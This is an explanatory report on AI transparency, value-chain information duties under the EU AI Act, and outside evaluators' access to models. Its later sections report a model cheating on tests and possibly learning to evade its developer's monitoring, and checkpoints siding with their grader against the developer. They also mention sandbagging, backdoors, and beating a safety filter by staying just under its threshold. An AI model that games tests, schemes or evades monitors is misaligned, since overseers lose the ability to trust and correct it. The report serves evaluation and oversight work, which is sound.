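Nearly every developer publishes good test results because they help to sell a model, but few publish the details needed to check them. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and an outside team measures 80%. Without the original prompts and settings, the team can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or the two tests differed. The team also can't rule out contamination, because no developer disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

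At least six of the 13 also had no published rule for naming and retiring versions, which makes it harder to match a result to the version now on sale.

The evaluator of the screening product would want to know whether the underlying model treats some groups of people worse than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of the most capable models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, the standard tests for such problems.

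Information on use is scarce partly because developers lack it. IBM and Writer told the researchers that their business customers do not report how much they use the models or for what purpose. This is some of the first direct evidence for the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues described. The researchers sometimes award a point to a developer that admits it lacks information and names the firm that has it. This is fair to the developer, but an evaluator may learn only which company to ask next.

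Open models usually come with a "model card", a short document describing the model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Over 90% gave the model's architecture and the measures used to evaluate it. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) adds that the depth of safety documentation depends on who made a model, not on how many people download it. A system builder therefore can't assume that a popular model is well documented. The builder also may not be able to tell whether a model's tendency to refuse certain requests came from its developer or from an earlier model it was built on.

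### Safety frameworks and their revisions

Twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these standards are demanding for a young industry. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most could promise far more without going beyond what some competitor has already promised.

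Much of the problem is vague wording. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used terms such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Most wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Internal checks were also weak, with seven of the 12 companies scoring zero on internal audit.

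Outsiders can use these documents to challenge developers, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project could raise the issue without access to the model, but more testing of the model could not have settled it because the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised.

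Developers also change their commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether each developer's own account of a revision would have told a reader about each change. Eight revisions with such accounts contained 392 material changes, and the accounts would not have told a reader about 64% of them. For about half of these undisclosed changes, the account mentioned the general kind of commitment but not what had happened to it. For the rest, 30% of all 392 changes, it gave no hint.

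Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed them. Developers failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version replaced that figure with a comparison to "historical rates", but the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access. The next version kept only an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not include this change in its 12-item list of changes.

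Zhu used a language model for the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. When two other models recoded a sample, the totals changed by a few points but the pattern stayed the same. Distinguishing a vague mention from a clear one takes judgement, so the 30% figure is safer to rely on than the 64% figure.

SB 53 does not seem to have helped so far. Developers left 60% of changes unidentified in the three framework revisions before it took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law by, but the result is unsurprising, because SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes but does not require them to list what they altered. Evaluators who rely on a framework can find unidentified changes by keeping their own copy and comparing it line by line with the next version. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most of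 its revisions, but did not publish one for its largest.

No one seems to have done a comparable study yet of the transparency reports that SB 53 requires. The first statements under California's training-data law, AB 2013, are not encouraging. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted one, in varying detail. Google posted a brief text covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini. It wrote that the datasets "may include" copyrighted material, so an evaluator still can't tell whether they do.

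### Outside testing before release

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared how eight companies used outside testers before releasing a recent model.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Longest access | Testers' freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Not stated | After company review |
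| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR and SecureBio | 2–3 weeks | Free for tests of the released model; earlier tests need approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | 3–5 weeks | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Over 5 weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government research academy | Not stated | Free after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | None mentioned | – | – |

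The length of access gives readers some idea of how much a tester could have attempted, though longer access is not always better, since a team might spend five weeks on one narrow question. Two weeks is enough to run prepared tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but probably not enough to design new ones after seeing how the model behaves.

If a developer can edit a report on its own model before publication, readers can't tell whether a missing result was never obtained or was cut. Google DeepMind's staff received the testers' data and wrote up the findings themselves. OpenAI had the final say over which excerpts appeared in its system card, although METR, one of its testers, published its own report in full.

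Much of this information came from the companies' answers to a survey, and the entries for xAI and Z.ai came entirely from those answers. xAI claimed the longest access of any company in the table and said its testers had used a version of the model without safety training. xAI did not name the testers, so outsiders cannot ask them to confirm this. The Transparency Index, which scored an earlier xAI model on public information, gave the company no points for disclosure about risk.

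The Future of Life Institute's later and broader assessment, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gave OpenAI the top mark for risk assessment, partly for its varied work with outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall. Anthropic ranked first but received only a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### AI agents

Companies disclose less further down the value chain, where models are turned into products. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or updating customer records with little supervision. They looked for 45 pieces of public information about each agent, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four companies replied with substantive comments.

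Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries for the 30 agents were empty. The researchers found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents and nothing on third-party testing for 23. Nine agents came with published scores on capability tests.

Almost all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish safety tests of their models. But those tests do not cover an agent's tools, memory or instructions. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also train the underlying model.

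The agents most like the screening product, those sold to businesses, had the largest gaps, with 66% of safety entries empty. Their makers tend to publish data security certificates instead. HubSpot, for example, lists several certificates for its Breeze agents and says that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but does not give the method or results. An employer could learn from such certificates that a supplier protects applicants' data, but not whether a hidden instruction in a CV can change the score.

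### What the scores leave out

All these studies record whether a company disclosed something, but they do not check whether it was true and give only limited evidence of whether it was useful. A developer could earn the Transparency Index's point for disclosing a risk evaluation even if any model would pass that evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting tests, warns that developers could present a high score for completeness as proof that the testing itself was good. The same warning applies to IBM's score of 95. IBM answered almost every question, but that does not show that its model is safer than Anthropic's.

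Companies can also raise their scores by learning how to answer the questions. Those that wrote their own reports for the Transparency Index scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. Part of the gap arose because they disclosed facts that no outsider could have found, which is a real gain in transparency. But the researchers had also supplied an example of a satisfactory answer to each question, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples.

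Low scores can mislead too. Staufer and colleagues searched only public sources, so an empty entry may mean that a company ran no test or that it shared the results only with its customers. None of the studies covers the documents that the AI Act requires developers to give to system builders or authorities. The scores therefore roughly reflect the information available to an evaluator working alone, but one hired by a system builder may have much better information.

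A better measure would be how often outsiders get the same results when they repeat a developer's tests. This can barely be measured yet, because only one risk evaluation among 13 developers is repeatable.

### Who can use what developers publish

Published information also has to reach people who can use it. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 people who use generative AI, 94 who build it or put it into products, and 56 who work on AI policy. The researchers asked each person how important 13 kinds of information were, from cited sources to independent audits, and whether an AI tool that person used provided them.

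The builders, policymakers and users gave similar ratings for importance, but 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers said that current practice reflected their needs very well, against 28% of the users. About three quarters of the builders had heard of system cards, compared with 29% of the users. The users who knew of them found them less useful than the builders did.

The survey measured what people believed was available, so it is a better guide to what information reaches them than to what companies publish. Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether independent audits were available. Smith and colleagues left such answers out when they calculated availability, so their figures probably make people seem better informed about audits than they are. They also recruited many of the policymakers through personal contacts, and these policymakers may be better informed than most.

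The information people want depends on the decision they face. Smith and colleagues found that 56% of builders put audits, training data or similar information among their top three needs when judging a single chatbot answer, compared with 77% when choosing between models. Users given a health question became much more interested in what the system should not be used for. Technical documents may therefore suit the system builder choosing a model for the screening product, while a recruiter needs a plain on-screen warning about which job applications the product scores badly.

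The survey did not include independent evaluators as a group. They can understand a system card as well as any builder, but they need the prompts, settings and version details that developers most often leave out. The survey also did not ask people judged by an AI system they had never used, such as rejected applicants.

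## How information passes between suppliers, system builders and deployers

Public documents contain little about a finished product such as the screening tool, so an evaluator has to get most of the useful information from the firms that supply, build and use it. In the EU, Article 25 of the AI Act governs what these firms must tell each other about high-risk systems, which include tools for ranking job applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) rewrote parts of the article. It also postponed the main high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

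Products already on sale by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The builder of the screening product therefore has a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes afterward. The amendments do not settle whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change, and the builder may not know when the host has installed one.

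### Who must help whom

Article 25(4) covers the ordinary case, in which a firm builds a high-risk system from other firms' parts. The builder and each third-party supplier of a system, model, tool, service, component or process must make a written agreement. According to the amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the builder needs to meet its own duties under the Act. On a plain reading, the builder of the screening product needs agreements with the developer, the cloud host, the data vendor and the web-search service.

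Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If a builder uses a free library to extract text from CVs, the volunteers who maintain the library do not need an agreement with the builder. But a company that releases an open model needs an agreement with every builder that puts the model into a high-risk system, including builders it does not know about. The article does not specify how they would make this agreement, though perhaps the model's licence could serve as one.

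Article 25(2) covers a firm that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one. If an employer uses a general office assistant instead of the screening product to rank its applicants, it changes the assistant's intended purpose and takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider. The assistant's maker no longer has those duties for this use, but it must help the employer meet them. The July amendments list three kinds of help: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The failure modes would be especially useful to an evaluator. If the maker discloses that the assistant tends to prefer longer documents, for example, the evaluator can pad a weak CV and see whether its rank improves.

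The maker can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use may be enough. Article 25(4) has no such exemption.

Two of the July changes make Article 25(4) harder for developers to ignore. The first adds "AI model" to the list of inputs that need an agreement. The earlier text named general-purpose models only as an exception to the open-source exemption, although Schnurr had read the word "components" as including models. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that officials wanted to extend the cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models. The second change lets authorities fine firms for breaching either paragraph. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small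 and medium-sized firms. Both sides have to make the agreement, so a builder that never asks its suppliers for anything could also be in breach.

Neither paragraph mentions evaluators. A supplier helps the builder so that the builder can comply, and an outside tester benefits only if the builder shares that help. The supplier may insist on confidentiality, so the builder should negotiate permission to share before signing. A clause letting the builder share documents and test access with a named evaluator, under the same confidentiality terms, would probably be enough.

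### Direct exchange and exchange link by link

Schnurr's paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, compares two ways for information to reach the builder. In direct exchange, the builder deals separately with every supplier. In sequential or chain-based exchange, it deals only with firms it already has contracts with, and each of those gets what it needs from its own suppliers. For example, the builder of the screening product would ask the cloud host about the model, and the host would ask the developer.

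The wording of Article 25(4) suggests direct exchange, because it mentions only agreements between the builder and its suppliers, but Schnurr prefers passing information along the chain. A builder cannot sign an agreement with a firm it cannot identify, or with one that does not know its product is in use. His hardest case is an AI agent assembled from several models and data sources, which an employer uses to analyse job applications. Finding and contracting with every supplier could be impossible. Passing information along the chain needs fewer agreements, relies on firms that know their own suppliers, and adapts when a supplier changes. He finds some legal support in Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which refers to inputs that the provider has "incorporated" into its system.

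Passing questions along the chain works less well for anyone who needs a precise answer, though there are good reasons for doing it. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the developer tested its model for bias on job applications in French. The builder forwards the question to the host, which asks the developer for "information on bias". The developer replies with its standard statement on fairness. Nobody has lied or refused to answer, but the evaluator still does not know whether the test was done and cannot ask the developer's testers a follow-up question.

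A weak contract anywhere in the chain can also keep information from reaching the system builder. Article 25(4) gives the host no claim on the developer, because the host is not the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr acknowledges that the article largely leaves out these earlier links and wants regulators to clarify how far each firm must pass the duties on. Until they do, the builder's best protection is to require the host to obtain specific items from the developer, and to ask for a named contact at the developer.

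Schnurr argues that a builder's request to a supplier is legitimate only if the builder needs the information to meet a particular duty. Otherwise, he argues, a supplier with many customers could be overwhelmed by speculative questions. He suggests what information each duty might justify requesting. For risk management, a supplier could state which risks it has identified and what it did about them. For data quality, it could provide records of a dataset's composition, known gaps and the results of bias checks. For accuracy, it could explain how performance varies between settings and what tends to make it worse.

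He also proposes that the more an input influences the risks of the finished system, the more the builder may ask about it. This is sensible but partly circular, since the builder may need the supplier's information to judge that influence. Testing can sometimes show the influence without that information. For example, the builder could score the same 500 applications with web search on and off. If 60 of them switch between "interview" and "reject", the builder has a strong case for asking the search service how it ranks pages.

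### Who speaks first, and through which channel

A supplier can volunteer information or wait for a request. Schnurr calls these "push" and "pull", a distinction he takes from an earlier proposal for standards on sharing assurance information. Push suits information the builder would not know to ask for, such as a model update or a newly found weakness. Pull suits questions that arise from a particular use, for example when an employer notices that applicants from one university have stopped getting high scores. Push is more work for the supplier, which has to keep a working contact at every firm that builds a high-risk system on its product.

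He recommends that agreements include both. For evaluators, advance notice of changes is probably the most valuable information a supplier can volunteer, because it shows when an old test result no longer applies. The contract could require the host to give 30 days' notice before replacing the model and to keep the old version running for the same period, so that the evaluator can test the two side by side.

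Schnurr matches three channels to the sensitivity of the information:

| Channel | What it suits | Example from the screening product |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | General facts about an input, with the version they cover | The languages the model handles |
| Exchange between two firms, under a confidentiality agreement | Performance figures, test methods, answers about one use | The model's error rate on French CVs |
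| An authority or a trusted third party | Internal procedures, sources of data, security weaknesses | The names of the companies whose hiring records the vendor sold |

The third channel gives independent evaluators a role. The data vendor may refuse to tell the builder whose records it bought, because the builder could then go to those companies directly. But the vendor might let an evaluator inspect the list and confirm to the builder that the records come from at least 40 employers in six countries. The builder would then have what it needs for its data-quality duties without learning the companies' names.

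The law does not explicitly provide for this channel. Article 25(4) requires suppliers to help the builder, and Schnurr thinks a contract can bring in a trusted third party because the builder still receives the assurance. Sending the information to an authority instead would change whom the supplier is obliged to inform. He suggests that official guidance could allow that change, but guidance cannot amend the article, so another amendment may be needed.

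### Limiting the duty to direct partners

Schnurr's most consequential proposal would limit duties under Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the builder concerning the high-risk system. A supplier could also stay outside the article by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms. That exclusion would not protect a supplier that has such a contract and either knowingly accepted the high-risk use or marketed its product for such uses.

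Schnurr is concerned that rules written for a few dangerous uses could spread to the whole digital economy. A search engine's operator cannot tell which of the millions of programs sending it queries are ranking job applicants. If it needed a written agreement for each of them, it might block automated queries altogether. Suppliers might also withdraw from fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. CERRE's project received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Some of these members would have fewer duties under this proposal, although Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions.

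For the screening product, the limit would leave out the most important firm, the model's developer. Only the developer knows what was in the training data, which bias tests the model failed and what changed in the last update, but it would have no duty to help under Article 25(4) because the builder reaches the model through the cloud host. The builder has contracts with the host and the data vendor, so both would have to help if those contracts "concern" the screening product. The host might reply that its contract concerns computing power. The search service would probably have no duty to help, since the builder has only accepted its standard terms.

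Other parts of the Act fill some of this gap. The developer must still give builders the basic documentation that Article 53 requires, even without a contract, but this doesn't include test results unless the builder asks for them. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the system's model can ask the AI Office for help. The Office must then supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. Independent evaluators have no right to request information from the Office in this way.

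The proposal makes more sense for services that a system calls while running than for models. A search engine would have to build a new system of agreements to comply. The developer of a general-purpose model already has to document it for builders, so answering further questions about high-risk uses would take much less work. The July amendments, which came after Schnurr's paper, move towards this distinction by adding models to the list of inputs in Article 25(4), but they leave open whether a developer needs a contract with the builder before the duty applies. The Commission could settle this in the guidelines it has to issue on the article.

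If developers could opt out by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms, a builder could ignore those terms and still sell the product, and the developer would no longer have to help anyone examine it. An evaluator could still report that the builder is using the model against its developer's terms, which an employer would want to know before buying.

### What employers send back

The employer also has to pass information to the builder, since only the employer sees the product at work. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers. The employer must follow the builder's instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor how the product performs. If it has reason to think the product poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the builder and the authorities without undue delay and stop using it. It must report a serious incident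 immediately, to the builder first.

Article 26 does not expressly require the employer to tell the builder about instructions or tools it has added. An employer might set the product to favour applicants who live within ten kilometres, which could shut out whole ethnic groups in a segregated city. If the additions change the product's purpose or substantially modify it, the employer may become the provider. Smaller changes can still alter the scores, and the builder may not learn of them unless the contract requires the employer to report them. An evaluator who tests the builder's demonstration version would miss the ten-kilometre rule, so they need a copy of the employer's settings.

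The employer must keep the product's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those it controls. If the product is built on a rented model, the employer's log might show that application 4127 scored 62 at 10:14, while the host's log holds the text that reached the model and the model version that processed it. An evaluator trying to explain one strange score would need both logs. Schnurr notes that builders typically cannot see logs kept by a supplier they reach over the internet, and suggests that agreements give them access when they suspect a risk. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, both logs may already have been deleted.

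Article 72 requires the builder to run a monitoring system that collects information on the product's use, including data from employers. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. A well-designed plan would have the employer report how often recruiters overrule the score, and for which kinds of applicant. An evaluator could use these figures to find the applications on which recruiters and the product disagree most.

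Some employers must also assess how the product affects fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that screens nurses would have to make an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same product would not. The assessment describes the process in which the hospital will use the product, how long and how often, which groups the product may affect and how, who oversees it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The hospital sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules.

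An evaluator can use such an assessment almost as a list of things to test. If the hospital writes that nurses who trained abroad may score badly because the product does not recognise their qualifications, the evaluator can start by testing how the product scores them. Since July, employers have been able to replace parts of this assessment with references to the one they make under data protection law, so an evaluator should ask for both documents.

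Registration in the EU's database is the only one of these disclosures designed mainly for the public. Under Article 49, the builder must register itself and the product. Public authorities must also register their use of it, with a summary of their rights assessment, and may not use a product that is missing from the database. Private employers do not register, so an outside researcher could find out that a city council uses the screening product, but not that the supermarket chain does. A builder that concludes its system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, but the July amendments removed the short public explanation of its reasons. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning.

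If the product causes a serious incident, the builder must report it to the authority under Article 73. The deadline is normally 15 days after the builder or the employer becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so unlawful discrimination by the screening product could qualify. The builder must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause, which preserves the evidence for any later test. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template.

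Discrimination in hiring is harder to notice than a crash or a death, because each employer sees only its own applicants. The supermarket chain might reject 30 older applicants without suspecting discrimination, even if 50 employers using the same product show the same pattern. Schnurr notes that the Act does not require suppliers to cooperate in incident investigations, except to the extent that Article 25(4) covers this. He suggests that suppliers tell builders about incidents in other products that use the same input, and that industries set up shared incident databases like those in aviation and cybersecurity.

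Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, have better access to information than private evaluators. The authority must inform them of incidents involving fundamental rights. They can also obtain documentation on a high-risk system through the authority if they need it for their work. The amended Article 77 requires this documentation to be in accessible language and a machine-readable format. A rejected applicant could therefore complain to an equality body, which could obtain documents unavailable to the applicant.

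The amendments postponed the duties in Articles 26 and 27 but not those in Article 73, which start on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there will probably be little incident reporting before then.

### What remains of Colorado's law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It defined a "developer" as any firm that builds or substantially modifies a high-risk system, which here would include the builder of the screening product. The builder would have had to give employers documentation on the system's purpose, limitations, foreseeable risks, training data, evaluation, and proper and improper uses. If it learned that the system might have caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the Attorney General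 and every deployer it knew of. This duty to notify is a push duty of the kind Schnurr recommends, and would have required the builder to warn the supermarket chain about such problems when another employer had found them.

The law never took effect in that form. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and xAI sued to block it in April. In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessments and the general duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Builders must still give deployers documentation on intended uses, the types of training data, known limitations and human review.

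### The bill of materials

Whichever law applies, the firms have to know what is in the product before they can ask useful questions about it. Software companies can list a product's components in a bill of materials, a term borrowed from manufacturing. These lists became well known after December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what a program does. Log4j was in a vast number of products, and many companies spent weeks finding out whether they used it. A company with a complete bill of materials could have searched it for Log4j.

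The US government had taken up the idea a few months earlier. After a presidential order in May 2021, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published seven minimum fields for such a list: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other unique identifier, how the components depend on each other, who compiled the list, and when. The identifier is often a fingerprint, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.

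Two bill-of-materials formats dominate, and both now cover AI. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added models and datasets in 2024. An entry can describe a model's training and known limitations, or a dataset's collection and known biases. CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, added models and datasets in 2023 and can include a model card. It can also list outside services, with their addresses and the data sent to them, so it suits a product that calls a search engine. G7 cybersecurity agencies have published voluntary guidance on AI bills of materials, with entries grouped under headings such as models, datasets, infrastructure and security.

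US federal agencies may still write contracts that entitle them to a bill of materials on request, but no government-wide rule requires them to. From 2022, suppliers had to attest that they developed their software securely, and agencies could demand a bill of materials as further evidence. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the attestation rule and left each agency to decide what evidence it needs.

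The EU is moving the other way. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of products with digital elements to draw up a machine-readable bill of materials covering at least the top-level software components. They must give it to authorities on request but do not have to publish it. The law largely excludes software that customers use only over the web, which is how many employers would use the screening product. The builder could still attach a bill of materials to its written agreements, and an employer could refuse to buy without one.

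### A bill of materials for the screening product

A short version, which the system builder might have compiled on 1 September 2026, could look like this:

| Component | Supplier | Version | Identifier | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening product | System builder | 3.2 | Release number | Employer |
| General-purpose model | Developer, through the cloud host | The host's name for the model | None; the builder never holds the file | Fine-tuned model |
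| Fine-tuned model | System builder, on the host's computers | Second training run, 9 April 2026 | The host's job number | Screening product |
| Past hiring records | Data vendor | Delivery of 14 March 2026 | Fingerprint of the file | Fine-tuned model |
| Scoring instructions | System builder | Revision 41 | Fingerprint of the text | Screening product |
| CV text extractor | Open-source project | 5.1.0 | Fingerprint of the file | Screening product |
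| Web search | Search service | None | Web address | Screening product |

The list works best for the text extractor, which is ordinary software. If someone finds a flaw in version 5.1.0, the builder can see at once that its product is affected. The list also works fairly well for the hiring records, since the fingerprint would show whether the builder's archived file is the one the vendor delivered. But the fingerprint does not show which employers the records came from, and the builder can enter only what the vendor has told it.

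The entry for the general-purpose model is much weaker. The builder copied the name from the host's website and has no file to compute a fingerprint from. The host could install an updated model under that name, add a filter or change how the model runs, and the list would look the same. Some hosts offer dated versions that they promise not to change, which helps while those versions remain available. Even then, the builder cannot confirm from the list that the host has kept its promise.

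The bill of materials can record that the product uses the search service, but not which pages the service will return, although those pages may influence an applicant's score as much as the scoring instructions do. This problem is greater with an agent that chooses its own tools. Its builder can list the 200 tools the agent is allowed to use, but an evaluator investigating one decision needs to know which three it used. Only a log made at the time can show this, so the bill of materials for such a product needs to be paired with a record of each run.

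The builder's list omits the developer's training data because the builder does not know what the data contains. It also omits the employer's ten-kilometre rule, which the employer added after the builder had compiled the list. An employer that wants a complete bill of materials has to add its own entries to the builder's.

A complete list of components would still be less useful for AI than for ordinary software. Security teams can check the names and versions in a software list against public catalogues of known flaws and learn within minutes which components need fixing. Catalogues of AI flaws are much less complete, and a hosted model without a stable version is hard to look up. If one builder discovers that a model marks down job applicants for career breaks, other builders using the same model have no standard place to find that out.

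## What outside evaluators are given access to

Documents can help an evaluator choose tests, but the evaluator also needs a model to run them on, and the publicly sold version is often unsuitable. If it doesn't explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen when asked, the model may lack the information, its safety training may have made it refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters because an attacker may get past a filter but cannot extract information the model lacks. Limits on customers' queries can also stop an evaluator from collecting enough answers for a reliable result.

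For some questions, even a special version of the model is not enough. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the most capable models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and misbehaved fairly openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have caught anything worse. METR may worry more if a later model misbehaves much less, since training could have made that model better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

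*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper addresses risks such as help with weapons, but the same parts matter to someone testing the screening product for bias.

### Access to the model

With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Before release, this can include much more than customers get. A "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, shows what the model could do for someone who defeated its safeguards. Testing with the filters switched off shows how much protection they provide. The raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, can help show whether the model was unable to do a task or deliberately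 underperformed. The main risk is that a dishonest tester could misuse this access, for example by asking a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack.

Black-box testing is weakest on rare behaviour, because testers cannot try every input. Even if they repeat a single prompt that produces a dangerous answer one time in a hundred, they have about a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 tries.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings. It can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. Suppose the model in the screening product ends each assessment with "interview" or "reject". Two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name might both get "interview", one with a probability of 95% and the other with 55%. If the product always picks the likelier word, a tester with log-probabilities would see the difference on the first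 run, but a black-box tester would get "interview" for both CVs however many times they repeated the test.

Grey-box evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own data, for example to remove its refusals and see what it can do without them. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model too. Grey-box access puts trade secrets at greater risk, because someone who collects enough log-probabilities can work out details such as the model's size. The data an evaluator used to remove the safeguards would also be dangerous if it leaked.

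With white-box access, evaluators can view and change the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network. They can also use gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the parameters would alter the output. Gradients let a red team search systematically for an attack instead of guessing at wordings. Other white-box methods can help find backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) or sandbagging (when a model deliberately does badly on a test). This much access might also let someone reconstruct parts of the model, or even its parameters.

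Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue that evaluators should go beyond black-box methods to uncover risks that outputs do not reveal. But most of the evidence comes from open models, which anyone can study in full. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model, so any estimate of how much more it would reveal there is still only a reasonable guess.

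Evaluators may also need earlier versions of the model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Apollo argues that signs of scheming may appear partway through training but no longer be visible in the final version, which is the only one that everybody tests. It has examined checkpoints, which are saved copies of an unfinished model, from an OpenAI training run. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint sided with the system grading it, against what the developer wanted, 40% of the time, and a late checkpoint did so 87% of the time. An evaluator with only the final version could not have seen this change. Apollo had first fine-tuned the checkpoints on synthetic documents, and the run included no safety training,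 so the figures do not describe a product on sale.

### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues sort the information an evaluator might receive into four kinds. The first is training data. If the developer removed most virology papers but estimates that some got past its filter, the evaluator can test what the model learned from them. But a full account of how the developer selects its data would let competitors copy the method.

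The second kind is the configuration of the product in use, including its system prompt, tools and settings. When a model gives an evasive answer, an instruction in the system prompt may be the cause. The software that lets a model work as an agent can also change its performance considerably, so an evaluator who tests without it may underestimate what the product can do.

Developers can also share their own test results, as anything from a yes-or-no statement to full transcripts. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. A developer can give such an assurance quickly, but evaluators cannot check it. Transcripts would show whether a low score reflected the model's inability or a badly designed test, but those from biology tests might contain instructions that the developer wants to keep from the public.

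The last kind of information concerns safeguards. If a filter blocks any request that it rates above 0.8 for danger, a red team that knows the threshold can write requests that score 0.79, but so could an attacker who obtained the same information.

The time available determines how much of this evaluators can use. With up to about three weeks, they mostly have to rely on ready-made tests. With more time, they can also fix errors and repeat surprising results. Long access takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also change the model before the evaluators finish testing.

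A developer can partly make up for a short test period by providing log-probabilities, which reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. But documents are a poor substitute for deeper access to the model. Even with the entire training dataset, an evaluator would find it very hard to detect a backdoor through black-box queries.

### Three access levels

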